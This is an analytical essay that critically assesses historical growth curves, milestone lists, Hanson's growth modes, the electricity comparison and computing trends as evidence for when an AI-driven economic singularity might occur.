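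He is right about the mathematics, but the reply is less useful for setting a date. Garfinkel's range for b before 1700 includes both 0 and 0.5. At 3 percent growth, a b of 0.5 puts the singularity 67 years away, and values near 0 put it many centuries away. "Any b above 0" therefore allows dates from this century to the remote future, and the evidence from before 1700 can't narrow that range or rule out a b of exactly 0.

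Roodman also conceded that it is quite plausible that growth accelerates in steps, and under his own model, output as high as that of 1820 had about a 1 in 10 chance. If growth did accelerate in steps, 1/(b·g) does not apply, because growth between steps doesn't rise with the size of the economy. Another step could still come, and it could be very large, but its timing would depend on what causes steps.

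### The slowdown since the 1960s

Growth since the 1960s is the strongest and best-measured evidence against extending these curves. World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in that decade and has since halved. Output growth has not fallen as clearly, but it has stopped rising. According to Roodman, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019. With b at 0.55, that doubling should have raised the growth rate by almost half, from 3.5 percent to about 5 percent, but growth did not reach that level.

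Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reports that output per person at the technological frontier has grown at a constant rate for even longer, 150 years, although growth in world output accelerated over the last ten thousand. He explains the difference by the fall in birth rates. For most of history, higher output led to a larger population, which produced more ideas, and those ideas raised output further. This feedback weakened once richer people began to have fewer children.

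In the hyperbolic theory, growth speeds up each time the economy becomes larger, so the evidence should be counted in doublings of output rather than years. World output has doubled between fifteen and sixteen times since 10,000 BCE. At 3 to 4 percent a year it doubles about every twenty years, so roughly three of those doublings have come since 1960. The period since 1960 is therefore about a fifth of the relevant record, and by far the most reliable part, but it lacks the acceleration that the theory requires.

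The slowdown may not be permanent. Roodman points out that economists have no simple theory of why growth per person has been so steady, since their standard models produce steady growth only by assuming that some input grows steadily. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per person kept rising by about 1.7 percent a year. Without a good explanation for this steadiness, he argues, it is hard to rule out a pause in acceleration that lasts a century or two. Christiano thought it more likely than not that acceleration would eventually resume, even after forty years of slowing growth.

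These are reasons to keep the possibility open, and Roodman uses them that way. He suggests that a forecaster who gives even a little weight to the hyperbolic model, alongside a conventional forecast of slow growth, should raise the odds of extreme outcomes. That advice is sound, but it concerns only how surprised people should be by such outcomes, so it does not support a particular date.

The accelerating-change premise is true of population and output over the last ten thousand years as a whole, whether growth rose smoothly or in steps, but false of the last sixty years. Because the data no longer follow the curve, a forecaster can't get a date by extending it and must instead explain why acceleration should start again. If the explanation is that AI will supply the ideas that growing populations once did, the date depends on when AI can do so, and the history of population and output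 contains no information about that.

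## Lists of milestones in the history of life and technology

Estimates of population and output go back a million years at most. Some writers have tried to measure acceleration over a far longer period by listing turning points, from the origin of life or of the galaxy to the computer, and calculating how quickly the gaps between them shrink. If the gaps have been shrinking for billions of years, the slowdown in growth since the 1960s could be a brief interruption of a much older trend.

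### How the charts are made

The compiler of a list of milestones chooses the turning points, dates each one in years before the present and calculates the gap to the next. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted these gaps against the dates, using logarithmic scales on both axes so that equal distances represented equal multiples. The points fell close to a straight line, from gaps of billions of years down to gaps of decades, and he offered this as evidence for his law of accelerating returns.

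One of these charts used a list that Modis had published in 2002. As Modis (2024) explains in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, he gathered dates from thirteen sources and grouped them into 28 "canonical milestones", from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he placed in 1995. Many of the milestones are clusters, such as one that combines nuclear energy, the structure of DNA, the transistor, the Second World War and Sputnik under the date 1950. Kurzweil left out the Big Bang and used the other 27.

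In 2003 the Russian physicist Alexander Panov presented a list of 20 events, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. He plotted the inverse of the gap between successive events, so that a gap of 50 years became a rate of 0.02 transitions per year. On average, each phase in his list was 2.67 times shorter than the one before. Phases that keep shrinking in this way converge on a finite date, as the doublings of a hyperbolic curve do, and Panov calculated that date to be 2004.

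In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) fitted the same type of curve to both lists, as a function of the calendar year t.

| List | Events | Milestones per year | Singular date | Variation the curve accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, as Kurzweil used it | 27 | 2.054 / (2029 − t) | 2029 | 99.89% |
| Panov | 20 | 1.886 / (2027 − t) | 2027 | 99.91% |

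Under these equations, milestones occurred about once a millennium 2,000 years before the singular date and about once a century 200 years before it. The curves are hyperbolic, but Kurzweil described the trend as exponential. Korotayev points out that an exponential curve has no singular date, so Kurzweil's date of 2045 did not come from this chart.

Panov's list has produced two dates, 2004 by his own method and 2027 by Korotayev's. The choice of method alone moved the result by 23 years, which is a reason to doubt the date even though the curve seems to fit almost perfectly.

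### A straight line from any list that thins out evenly

Suppose that someone writing in 2026 lists one event from 1 billion years ago, one from 100 million, one from 10 million and so on, down to one from last year. The gap after the oldest event is 900 million years, the gap after the next is 90 million, and every later gap is also 90 percent of the time that has passed since the event. The rate is therefore

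1 / (0.9 × years before 2026) = 1.11 / (2026 − t)

This is Korotayev's equation with a perfect fit and a singular date of 2026, the year of writing, and the result would be the same whatever the events were. If the same person had followed the same rule in 1826, the singular date would have been 1826.

More generally, if each event lies r times as far back as the next, the numerator of the fraction is r/(r − 1). When r is 2, the numerator is also 2, which is close to both fitted values. The distances in Modis's list roughly halve at each step. Its early entries lie 4 billion, 2 billion, 1 billion, 430 million and 210 million years back, and its late ones 225, 100 and 50 years back.

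A list might thin out like this because change really has accelerated, or because people remember and record more of the recent past. The shape of the curve can't distinguish the two, but the singular date might. It should stay the same whenever the list is compiled if the acceleration is real, and shift with the time of compilation if the pattern comes from memory. Korotayev mentions several earlier attempts. In 1909, Henry Adams got 1921 from one calculation and 2025 from another. In 2001, Sergey Grinchenko got 1981. Apart from Adams's second figure, these dates and Panov's 2004 all lie within about twenty years of the time of writing, as the memory explanation predicts. The methods differed, though, so this is only suggestive.

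The close fit adds little support for the trend. A gap between two events cannot be longer than the time elapsed since the first, because the second is also in the past. The two quantities on the chart would therefore rise together even if the compiler had picked events at random. The logarithmic scale also makes large deviations look small. In Modis's list, the gap varies from 34 to 90 percent of the elapsed time, yet the curve accounts for 99.89 percent of the variation because the rates vary by a factor of more than a hundred million.

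*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) reprints a 2012 passage in which Modis himself wondered whether there was any large-scale acceleration at all. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet. He asked whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook was. He wrote that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the apparent acceleration.

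Modis now replies that events of the very highest importance should survive the passage of time, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for anyone to have forgotten a major one. These replies don't address the opposite error, which is overrating what is new. Modis argues that people recognised the internet and AI as milestones instantly, but they would also have done so if they were overrating them. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) lists social media as part of the latest milestone, alongside AI and big data.

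His newer method also causes some of the thinning towards the past. For the 2025 study he collected 128 events, 25 of them from ChatGPT, and sorted them into time bins that widen geometrically towards the past. He took the peaks of the resulting clusters as his 14 milestones. Where each bin covers many thousands of years, peaks can't be a century apart, so the early milestones had to be far apart however evenly the events were spread.

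### How independent the lists are

Korotayev had serious doubts when he first saw these lists, and he still objects to the selection, description and dating of many of the events. But the agreement between the lists persuaded him. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, and neither knew of the other. Modis relied on English-language sources and Panov mostly on Russian ones, and the version of Panov's list that Korotayev used shared no sources with Modis's. (A later English version cited the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, as Modis had.) Only one event, the origin of life, has roughly the same name and date in both lists. Modis lists ten events between 400 million and 150,000 years ago and Panov lists seven, with little overlap.

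So the two men worked separately, but they drew on the same geology, archaeology and history, and both looked back from about the year 2000. Two people who look back from the same date and list fewer events the further back they go, at the same steady rate, will get nearly the same equation whatever events they choose.

The differences between the lists arguably count against Korotayev's conclusion. If nature and history contained a definite series of turning points, independent compilers should have found many of the same ones. Instead, they chose different turning points at similar intervals, which is easier to explain if they shared a habit of selection than if they had all discovered a real pattern. A better test would set the criteria for a milestone in advance and apply them equally to every period, but there is too little evidence to do this for most of the past.

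Where a list begins also matters. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) identifies a separate, decelerating pattern in the first few billion years of the universe, whereas Modis's 2002 study assumed one law from the Big Bang onwards.

### Modis's logistic reading

Modis does not think that his own list points to a singularity. He assumes that the importance of a milestone is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, and that all his milestones are about equally important. The complexity each one adds is then

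complexity added = constant / years to the next milestone

The closer together milestones are, therefore, the more complexity each one adds. Modis plots this added complexity against each milestone's place in the sequence instead of its calendar year, and fits two curves. In the exponential fit, the complexity added per milestone keeps multiplying and the gaps between milestones soon shrink to nothing. In the logistic fit, total complexity follows an S-curve, so the amount each milestone adds rises to a peak and then falls, and the gaps lengthen again.

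The exponential and logistic curves fitted the 2002 data about equally well, although the exponential overshot the most recent point. Their forecasts were very different. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* also treats the first half of a logistic curve as only one possible reading of Modis's data.

| Milestone after the internet (1995) | Logistic forecast | Exponential forecast |
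|---|---|---|
| First | 2033 | 2009 |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 |
| Fourth | 2270 | 2020 |
| Fifth | 2515 | 2021 |

In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, which grew out of an invitation to speak in 2021, Modis reported that none of the five exponential milestones had appeared. Korotayev's equation for the same list is little more accurate. Starting from 1995, it predicts new milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, each comparable to the internet or the industrial revolution.

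By 2025 Modis had decided that one milestone, AI, had arrived after all, in 2023. He treats it as the milestone that the logistic curve forecast for 2033. It came ten years before that date and fourteen years after the exponential forecast, so the logistic curve was closer. But Modis decides what counts as a milestone, and there is no agreed standard for checking his choices. An advocate of the exponential could propose smartphones, social media and gene editing as milestones and claim that its forecast was much more accurate.

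The evidence that complexity has peaked is weaker than Modis's fitted curve suggests. In his latest dates, the gaps between milestones from the Renaissance to AI are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. They are shrinking more slowly than before but have not begun to lengthen. Modis can't calculate the complexity of the fourteenth milestone, AI, until a fifteenth arrives, so his measurements end at the thirteenth, the internet. His curve peaks later, at about milestone 13.7, so the decline is entirely extrapolated.

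The new fit puts the next milestone at 2050 to 2052. It may be a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. The old fit put the milestone following the one in 2033 at 2078, so one judgment about AI moved the forecast by more than 25 years. In 2026 Modis described the method as a heuristic indicator rather than a precise measure, which seems right.

### A model of how milestones accumulate

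All of these fits describe a pattern without explaining it. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, supply a possible mechanism. They begin from the theory of the adjacent possible, which holds that new things arise when existing things combine. If M is the number of milestones so far, the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with M, and so does the rate of new milestones:

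dM/dt = ν·e^(βM)

Here ν (nu) sets the timescale and β (beta) measures how much each milestone speeds up the next. Writing ρ (rho) for the rate dM/dt, the equation implies

dρ/dt = β·ρ²

This is hyperbolic growth in the rate of milestones, the same form that Korotayev fitted. The derivation shows that real acceleration could produce such a curve, but it is weak evidence that acceleration did, since a list that thins out evenly for any other reason would fit the model equally well.

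Bellina and colleagues fitted the model and got a singular date of about 2058 (plus or minus 18 years) from Modis's list and about 2016 (plus or minus 3 years) from Panov's. They counted Modis's dates back from 2020, but he had counted from 2000, so the first date should be about 2038. Even with this correction, the two dates are more than twenty years apart, whereas Korotayev's dates from the same lists were two years apart. The date from Panov's list had also passed before Bellina and colleagues published.

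Under their formula, the dates are so unstable because each depends heavily on a single gap between milestones. The singularity comes 1/(β·ρ) years after the last milestone whose gap is known, or that gap divided by β. For Modis's list, the gap is the 45 years from the 1950 cluster to the internet. The value of β, estimated from ten billion years of history, is 0.513, so the singularity falls 88 years after 1950. Each year added to the gap makes the date about two years later. If Modis had dated the internet to 1990 instead of 1995, the singularity would have come about ten years sooner.

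Bellina and colleagues warn against taking any such date literally, partly because the infinity appears only when the model treats time and milestones as continuous, whereas real milestones come one at a time. Calculating step by step, they put the next two in 2045 and 2065 (2025 and 2045 with Modis's own starting year), on either side of their singular date. This argument is not conclusive, because each gap in their calculation is about a third shorter than the last. If they continued, they would still get infinitely many milestones by shortly after 2100. The infinity disappears if the model advances in fixed steps, such as a year, but then the number of milestones per year soon becomes absurdly high.

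Their other warning is stronger and also applies to sceptics of the singularity. Korotayev reads the dates of 2027 and 2029 as signs of a turning point after which change will slow. He draws an analogy with world population, which left its own hyperbolic curve some decades before the singular date. Bellina and colleagues reply that the model contains no limits on resources or anything else that could cause a slowdown, so we can't use its singular date to predict when one will begin.

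## Comparisons with the agricultural and industrial revolutions

Almost every historian accepts two large breaks: the spread of farming, which began about ten thousand years ago, and the industrial revolution. Lists of milestones contain dozens of other turning points, but these are disputed, so the two large breaks are the best evidence for the past-transitions premise. We can't tell from the estimates of population and output whether growth sped up smoothly or in steps. Karnofsky points out in *A note on historical economic growth* that if it sped up in steps, another step may be possible. The earlier steps might then indicate when the next one will come and how fast the economy will grow after it.

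### Hanson's growth modes

The most developed attempt to find out is Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised until the end of 2000). He proposed that the world economy grows exponentially at a steady rate for a very long time, then switches to a much faster steady rate. Each period is called a growth mode.

His data were DeLong's estimates of world output, which he measured by the number of people it could support at subsistence. He replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones from genetic research, which put the population at about ten thousand two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. The series has 54 data points, and only those two come before 10,000 BC.

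Hanson fitted the series in two ways. One model simply adds several exponential terms together. The other, which he preferred, combines an old mode x and a new mode y with a constant a that controls how suddenly one replaces the other:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is ordinary addition. A higher a makes the switch more abrupt, and a value close to zero makes it very slow. Hanson estimated that a was 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. He suggested that the switch to farming was sharp because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while the switch to industry was more gradual because better farming freed workers for industry, which in turn improved farming.

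| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred model | Round figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 250,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 900 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 15 years |

The round figures come from Hanson's 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*. Both models fit well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best simple hyperbola, but each has eight adjustable constants. In the discussion of Garfinkel (2020), *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano objected that a model with more constants should fit much better anyway, and that three plain exponentials fit the period since 1500 terribly.

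Hanson's preferred model deals with that period by stretching out the industrial transition, so that the industrial mode overtakes the farming mode only in 2020. When the two modes are equal in size, the economy's growth rate is the average of theirs, which are about 0.08 and 11 percent a year. The world economy should therefore have been growing by about 5.5 percent a year around 2020. Actual growth before the pandemic was between 3 and 4 percent, so the slowdown is a problem for this model as well as for the smooth hyperbolic fits.

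### How Hanson infers the next mode's speed and date

To predict the next mode, Hanson assumes that it will resemble the earlier ones in how much faster it is than its predecessor and in how much the economy grows before it arrives. The speed is easy to work out from the round figures:

- Farming grew 250,000/900, or about 280 times as fast as foraging.
- Industry grew 900/15, or 60 times as fast as farming.
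- The next doubling time would be between 15 years/280, which is about three weeks, and 15 years/60, which is three months.

IEEE Spectrum printed a shorter range, "a week to a month", which doesn't follow from a 15-year doubling time but is roughly consistent with the preferred model's 6.3 years.

*The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (Hanson, 2004) describes what such a transition might look like if it were as gradual as the industrial one. In its example, world growth is 6 percent in 2040, a noticeable 8 percent in 2042, 14 percent in 2043, 50 percent in 2044, 150 percent in 2045 and 500 percent in 2046. The years are illustrative, but the model does imply that growth would go from barely noticeable to overwhelming in about five years.

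The date is harder to infer. Hanson counted how many times the economy doubled in each earlier mode and asked when the industrial mode would have doubled as many times. He also tried a comparison with the growth of the largest animal brains over half a billion years, but warned that brain size is not directly comparable with economic output.

| Model | What stays similar between modes | Dates from human modes | Date from brain growth |
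|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | Growth of the whole economy | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| Preferred model | Growth of the whole economy | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| Preferred model | Growth of the leading mode alone | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

The ten dates span two centuries, and three of them had already passed when Hanson calculated them. He also refitted the preferred model using only data up to 1900. The estimated doubling time of industry changed only from 6.3 to 6.4 years, but the date when industry overtakes farming moved from 2020 to 2060. He concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

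His published forecasts varied in the same way. In June 1998, Hanson put the transition about a century and a half away in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), using a different method based on the supply of and demand for investment. That same month, he put it within about fifty years in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), an online message announcing the growth-mode paper. By May 2000, the growth-mode paper said that a dramatic change within a century was likely, but in December Hanson (2000) wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" one. The 2004 essay gave seventy years.

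### What two jumps can show about a third

Suppose that Hanson is right about the pattern, and that all three jumps in speed are independent draws from the same distribution. The third jump is then equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest, so it has a one in three chance of falling between the other two. Even someone who accepts the whole theory should therefore give the range of three weeks to three months a two in three chance of being wrong.

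A stronger assumption, that the logarithms of the jumps follow a bell curve, narrows the range a little. The standard formula for predicting a third value from two then gives an 80 percent range for the next jump of a factor of about 2 to 7,700, so the economy would double in somewhere between 17 hours and seven years. The 95 percent range is wide enough that the next mode could be slower than the present one.

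The two jumps are also uncertain. Hanson's simple-sum model splits the 60-fold jump from farming to industry into two jumps, of about 15-fold and 4-fold, with the unnamed mode in between. This model fits almost as well as the preferred one, and if the next jump resembled its smallest, the economy would double every four years.

The evidence for the jump of 280 is even thinner. Hanson puts the population at ten thousand two million years ago and four million when farming began. But DeLong (2026), in *WEEK 2*, an economic history course outline, starts from ten thousand foragers only 75,000 years ago. If foragers multiplied from ten thousand to four million in the 65,000 years before farming, their population doubled every 7,500 years, and growth under farming was about 8 times as fast, not 280. DeLong's figure may represent a low point after a disaster, in which case growth from that point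 would be a poor guide to normal growth. Garfinkel, though, replying to Christiano, guessed that climate and human evolution explain most of the variation in population before farming. In that case, there may have been no steady foraging mode to measure.

The date has similar problems. By Hanson's count in 2008, the economy had doubled nine times under foraging, seven times under farming and ten times under industry, so he wrote that we "seem already overdue" for a transition. But even at its start, a third era had a one in three chance of outlasting the first two. Now that it has, their lengths set no upper limit on how much longer it might last. His alternative date of 2075 came from the sixteen doublings of brain growth. At 15 years per doubling, the six more needed to reach sixteen would have taken until 2098, so that date also assumed faster growth.

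The pattern also can't continue for long. If the next mode doubled the economy every two weeks and lasted eight doublings, it would be over in about four months. Another jump of 150 would bring a mode that doubled every two hours and ended within a day, and infinitely many further modes would fit into the following hours. Roodman noticed that a series of separate jumps therefore leads to a singularity, just as his smooth model does. Hanson expected physical limits to stop the process within a few decades at most. Two jumps are not enough evidence that another will come before the series ends, and Roodman gives significant weight to the possibility that all the jumps are already behind us.

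### What made the two revolutions transitions

Neither revolution was sudden by the standards of the people who lived through it. Farming began separately in several parts of the world over thousands of years. It spread across Europe at around a kilometre a year and took more than two thousand years to get from Greece to Britain. Hanson's *Testing My Growth Model* cites a report of a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artefacts typical of much later sites, which suggests that village life began very early. He welcomed this as support for his view that growth sped up smoothly over tens of thousands of years before farming reached full speed. The finding fits less well with his earlier estimate that the switch to farming was sharper than the switch to industry.

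Farming did not make most people better off. According to DeLong, people who gave up hunting and gathering for wheat, rice and maize became shorter, sicker and more unequal, and until about 1500 better technology mostly fed more people, as in Kremer's model. Economists can still count farming as an enormous acceleration because they measure total output, which rose with population. As a precedent, it therefore supports a forecast of a larger economy, but not of a higher standard of living.

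Industrialization eventually raised living standards, but slowly. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimates that British output per person hardly grew between 1760 and 1780, then rose by about a third of a percent a year until 1801 and half a percent until 1831. At half a percent a year, income takes 140 years to double. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but Crafts found that steam power brought its gains only after 1830, because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy (cited in IMF, 2025).

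Historians don't agree on a single cause of the Industrial Revolution. Robert Allen stresses Britain's high wages and cheap coal, Joel Mokyr a culture that spread useful knowledge, and Douglass North the security of property. Hanson tentatively proposed that the new mode was a scientific one, in which specialists exchanged knowledge through their own networks. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. Christiano suspects that farming looks more like a single innovation only because it is so remote that we ignore nearly all the details.

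Most of these accounts imply that many institutions had to change together. If so, one new technology is weak evidence that another transition has begun. The steam engine would have looked like the start of a transition in 1769, but so would many inventions that had no visible effect on the growth rate. Hanson agrees, and leaves fire, writing, printing and computers out of his list of modes.

### What a new transition would have to share with them

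The comparison is informative only if a new transition would have a similar cause. Hanson suggests that each growth mode becomes possible only once the economy is large or dense enough. If so, we might be able to predict the timing of the next one from the size of the economy. But he proposes a different cause for the next mode, machines that can do nearly all human work. Farming and industry still needed people, and Hanson notes that machines have so far mostly raised the value of human labour. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, argues that even the industrial revolution is too small a comparison, because people who lost their physical work to machines could turn to mental work. If AI is more important for this reason, past transitions are also a poorer guide to it.

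The speed of a third transition is also hard to predict. In calendar time, the switch to farming took a few millennia and the switch to industry a few centuries, which suggests that a third would take generations. Hanson points out that each switch took less time than the economy had previously needed to double, which suggests that a third would take less than 15 years. But the two switches took very different shares of the old doubling time. If "a few" means three, farming took about 1 percent of it and industry about a third, which for a doubling time of 15 years would be about two months and five years. Which measure is right depends on what limited the speed of the earlier transitions. If it was the pace at which people learn, raise children and change laws, calendar time is the better guide, at least for as long as people have to do those things.

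The change would also have to be broad. Hanson argues in IEEE Spectrum that an improvement confined to one small sector could not multiply the growth rate, since energy, transport and construction each make up only a small percentage of a rich economy. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so he suggests the change could come from machines that replace labour in general. AI that does some tasks well but leaves the rest to people would not be broad enough.

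The earlier transitions were hardly noticeable to the people living through them. Under farming, output grew by about 5 or 6 percent in a seventy-year lifetime. Malthus published his theory of population in 1798, almost forty years after the conventional start of the industrial revolution, and still expected most people to stay poor. The lack of visible acceleration today is therefore only weak evidence against a slow transition. It is much stronger evidence that Hanson's five-year version has not begun, because growth statistics would reveal that version within a year or two.

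### Electricity as the rival comparison

Hanson had his own doubts about fast transitions. When the programmer Hal Finney circulated the 2004 essay, he quoted an earlier passage in which Hanson wrote that the world economy takes "a lot of time" to absorb even widely useful technologies such as the computer. Finney asked how this fitted with a sudden shift to a new growth mode. Many economists would answer that it doesn't, and that AI should be compared with electricity instead.

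Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that many later inventions depended on. Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarises a 1990 paper in which the economic historian Paul David looked to the history of the dynamo, or electric generator, for an explanation of why computers had done so little for productivity. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half, and the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s.

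Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* attributes the delay to the layout of factories. A steam-powered factory had one engine turning a central shaft, and the machines stood in lines along it. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor changed little. To gain much, the owner had to give each machine its own motor and then rearrange the factory around the flow of materials, which meant redesigning the building and most of its equipment. The IMF finds that other technologies also required reorganization. Steam moved workers into factories, and information technology changed how firms ran their administration. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, adds that the gains from such technologies are real but very uneven across sectors.

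Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They separate four stages: the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, the decision to adopt them, and the wider diffusion that may require changes in firms, laws and social norms. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods need not speed up diffusion. In a slide presentation of the argument, Narayanan says the transformative effects will unfold over decades.

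Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that effects will be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology. They give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment even though everyone can see the consequences of not modernising. They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but the economic effect depends on how many use it, for how long and for what.

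Baily, Byrne and colleagues take a position between the two comparisons. They argue that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and an "invention of a method of invention", like the compound microscope, because it makes research more efficient. They consider this encouraging for productivity, but warn that revolutionary technologies have historically taken a long time to integrate.

### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

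Some people expect AI to spread faster than electricity did because firms wouldn't have to reorganise to use it. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants around the electric motor, but a machine that could do a whole job as a person does it would fit into a firm that already employs people. The firm could also copy one trained system as often as it liked, which is the core of Hanson's answer to his own earlier doubt. He compares human tasks to land and machine ability to a rising sea. For a long time the sea covers a little more land each year, but if most human jobs lie on a wide plateau, a small further rise floods nearly all of them at once. The history of electrification can't refute this, because no motor came close to replacing workers in general. But the argument applies only once AI can do most human jobs, and until then firms have to reorganise around what it can't do.

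Growth could accelerate without every existing firm changing. Christiano describes an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two while the rest grows normally. Once it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds about 10. Similarly, in the earlier revolutions, a small, fast-growing sector became large enough to raise the average growth rate. Christiano considers his scenario reasonably plausible but doubts it would be fast enough to count as a sudden takeoff.

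In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Her objection is sound. Steam was a general-purpose technology that took decades to affect productivity, yet it was part of the industrial revolution, so a technology can spread slowly and still be part of a transition on the largest scale. The comparison with electricity therefore counts mainly against the claim that such a transition will happen soon.

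Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems start to improve themselves repeatedly, but they argue that even this would not remove the external obstacles. When they wrote the guide in 2025, they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving repeated self-improvement. No earlier general-purpose technology could improve its own design, so evidence about the automation of research, rather than historical comparison, will have to settle that point.

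The electricity comparison doesn't provide a date either. A forty-year lag would put the main effects of AI in the 2050s if counted from the neural networks of 2012, and in the 2060s if counted from ChatGPT in 2022. The lag's length is also uncertain, because it is estimated from a few technologies that spread at different speeds.

### A rough frequency

The two revolutions show that the growth rate of the world economy can rise many times over. Steady growth for as long as anyone can remember therefore doesn't make a large change impossible. A farmer in 1600 could have pointed to a much longer record of steady growth, and the industrial revolution still followed.

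A forecaster might also estimate how often such transitions occur. By Hanson's count, the economy has doubled 26 times since foraging began, with two transitions, or one for every 13 doublings. At the present pace of about twenty years per doubling, the economy would double five times in the next century, which implies a roughly one in three chance of another transition. But two transitions in ten thousand years imply a chance of about 2 percent per century. Doublings are the better measure if transitions come from people trying new ways of producing things, because people make more attempts in a larger economy. Even then, two transitions are compatible with a true rate from about one in a hundred doublings to one in four.

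Economic growth has sped up greatly in the past for reasons that nobody fully understands, so it is reasonable to assign some probability to another increase. Davidson calls this an ignorance perspective. The probability applies to a whole century, with no year in it treated as more likely than another. A narrower forecast requires evidence about the technology that is supposed to cause the change.

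## Trends in computing and AI capability

A forecast narrower than "some time in the next century" needs evidence about the technology expected to cause the change. Computing has longer and better records than any other candidate technology, and since 2025 forecasters have also had a popular measure of what AI systems can do. The records and the measure are both relevant to the accelerating-change premise, but they cover only one field.

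### Moore's law and the law of accelerating returns

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later cofounded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a given area of chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Moore's law held up for more than half a century, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil treats Moore's law as one case of his law of accelerating returns. He argues that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design, and he expects the trend to outlast the transistor. His main data series tracks how many calculations per second a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation, from 1939 to 2023, with rougher figures back to the 1880s. A dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote the book as it had in 2005, a doubling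 about every 16 months.

A succession of S-curves doesn't necessarily produce exponential growth. Suppose each new technology improves performance a thousandfold before it levels off. If each one lasts 20 years, performance doubles every two years on average and the overall trend is exponential. If each lasts longer than the one before, the trend slows down, and if each is shorter, it speeds up. Kurzweil's law is therefore a prediction about the size and timing of improvements from technologies that nobody has invented yet. Computing has moved from mechanical calculators to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, which gives only a few transitions to learn from. Modis expects such transitions to stop eventually, so that the overall trend is itself one large S-curve.

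Ordinary processors stopped getting much faster at single calculations in the mid-2000s. The last seven points in an updated version of Kurzweil's chart are all Nvidia graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once. This supports Kurzweil's argument, because a new design did take over as the old one levelled off. But graphics processors mainly speed up work that programmers can split into parallel parts. Training neural networks is such work, so the trend has continued for AI, while much other software has benefited less.

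It's also unclear whether time drives the improvement. Wright's law, an older rule, says that the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage each time its total past production doubles. A 2013 comparison by Béla Nagy and his colleagues, reported by MIT News, found that Moore's law and Wright's law fit past data equally well. The two rules give the same curve while production grows exponentially. If production slows, improvement also slows under Wright's law, so a forecaster who extends Moore's law to a date is also assuming that the industry will keep expanding. Expansion has been getting more expensive, and the investor Steve Jurvetson noted in 2004 that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years.

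### Faster than exponential growth

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) tested whether the performance of information technology grows exponentially. It used six data series: storage per unit of volume and per dollar, and transmission speed and calculating speed, each in absolute terms and per dollar. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. Each series includes only record-breaking machines, so it traces the best performance available at each date.

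Their main curve is the hyperbola dx/dt = a·x^(1+b) in a different notation, and it becomes exponential when b is zero. They also accounted for something earlier work on the same data had ignored, which is that a series above its trend one year tends to be above it the next. In all six series b was above zero by a statistically significant amount, so doubling times had been getting shorter for over a century.

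Nagy and colleagues calculated a finite-time singularity for each series but concluded that the uncertainties were "much too large to enable any meaningful timing" of these dates. They then tried three other curves:

- a plain exponential, which they could reject for all six series
- two exponentials joined at a break, which scored slightly better than the hyperbola on five of the six
- Kurzweil's double exponential, which scored worse than the hyperbola on four of the six

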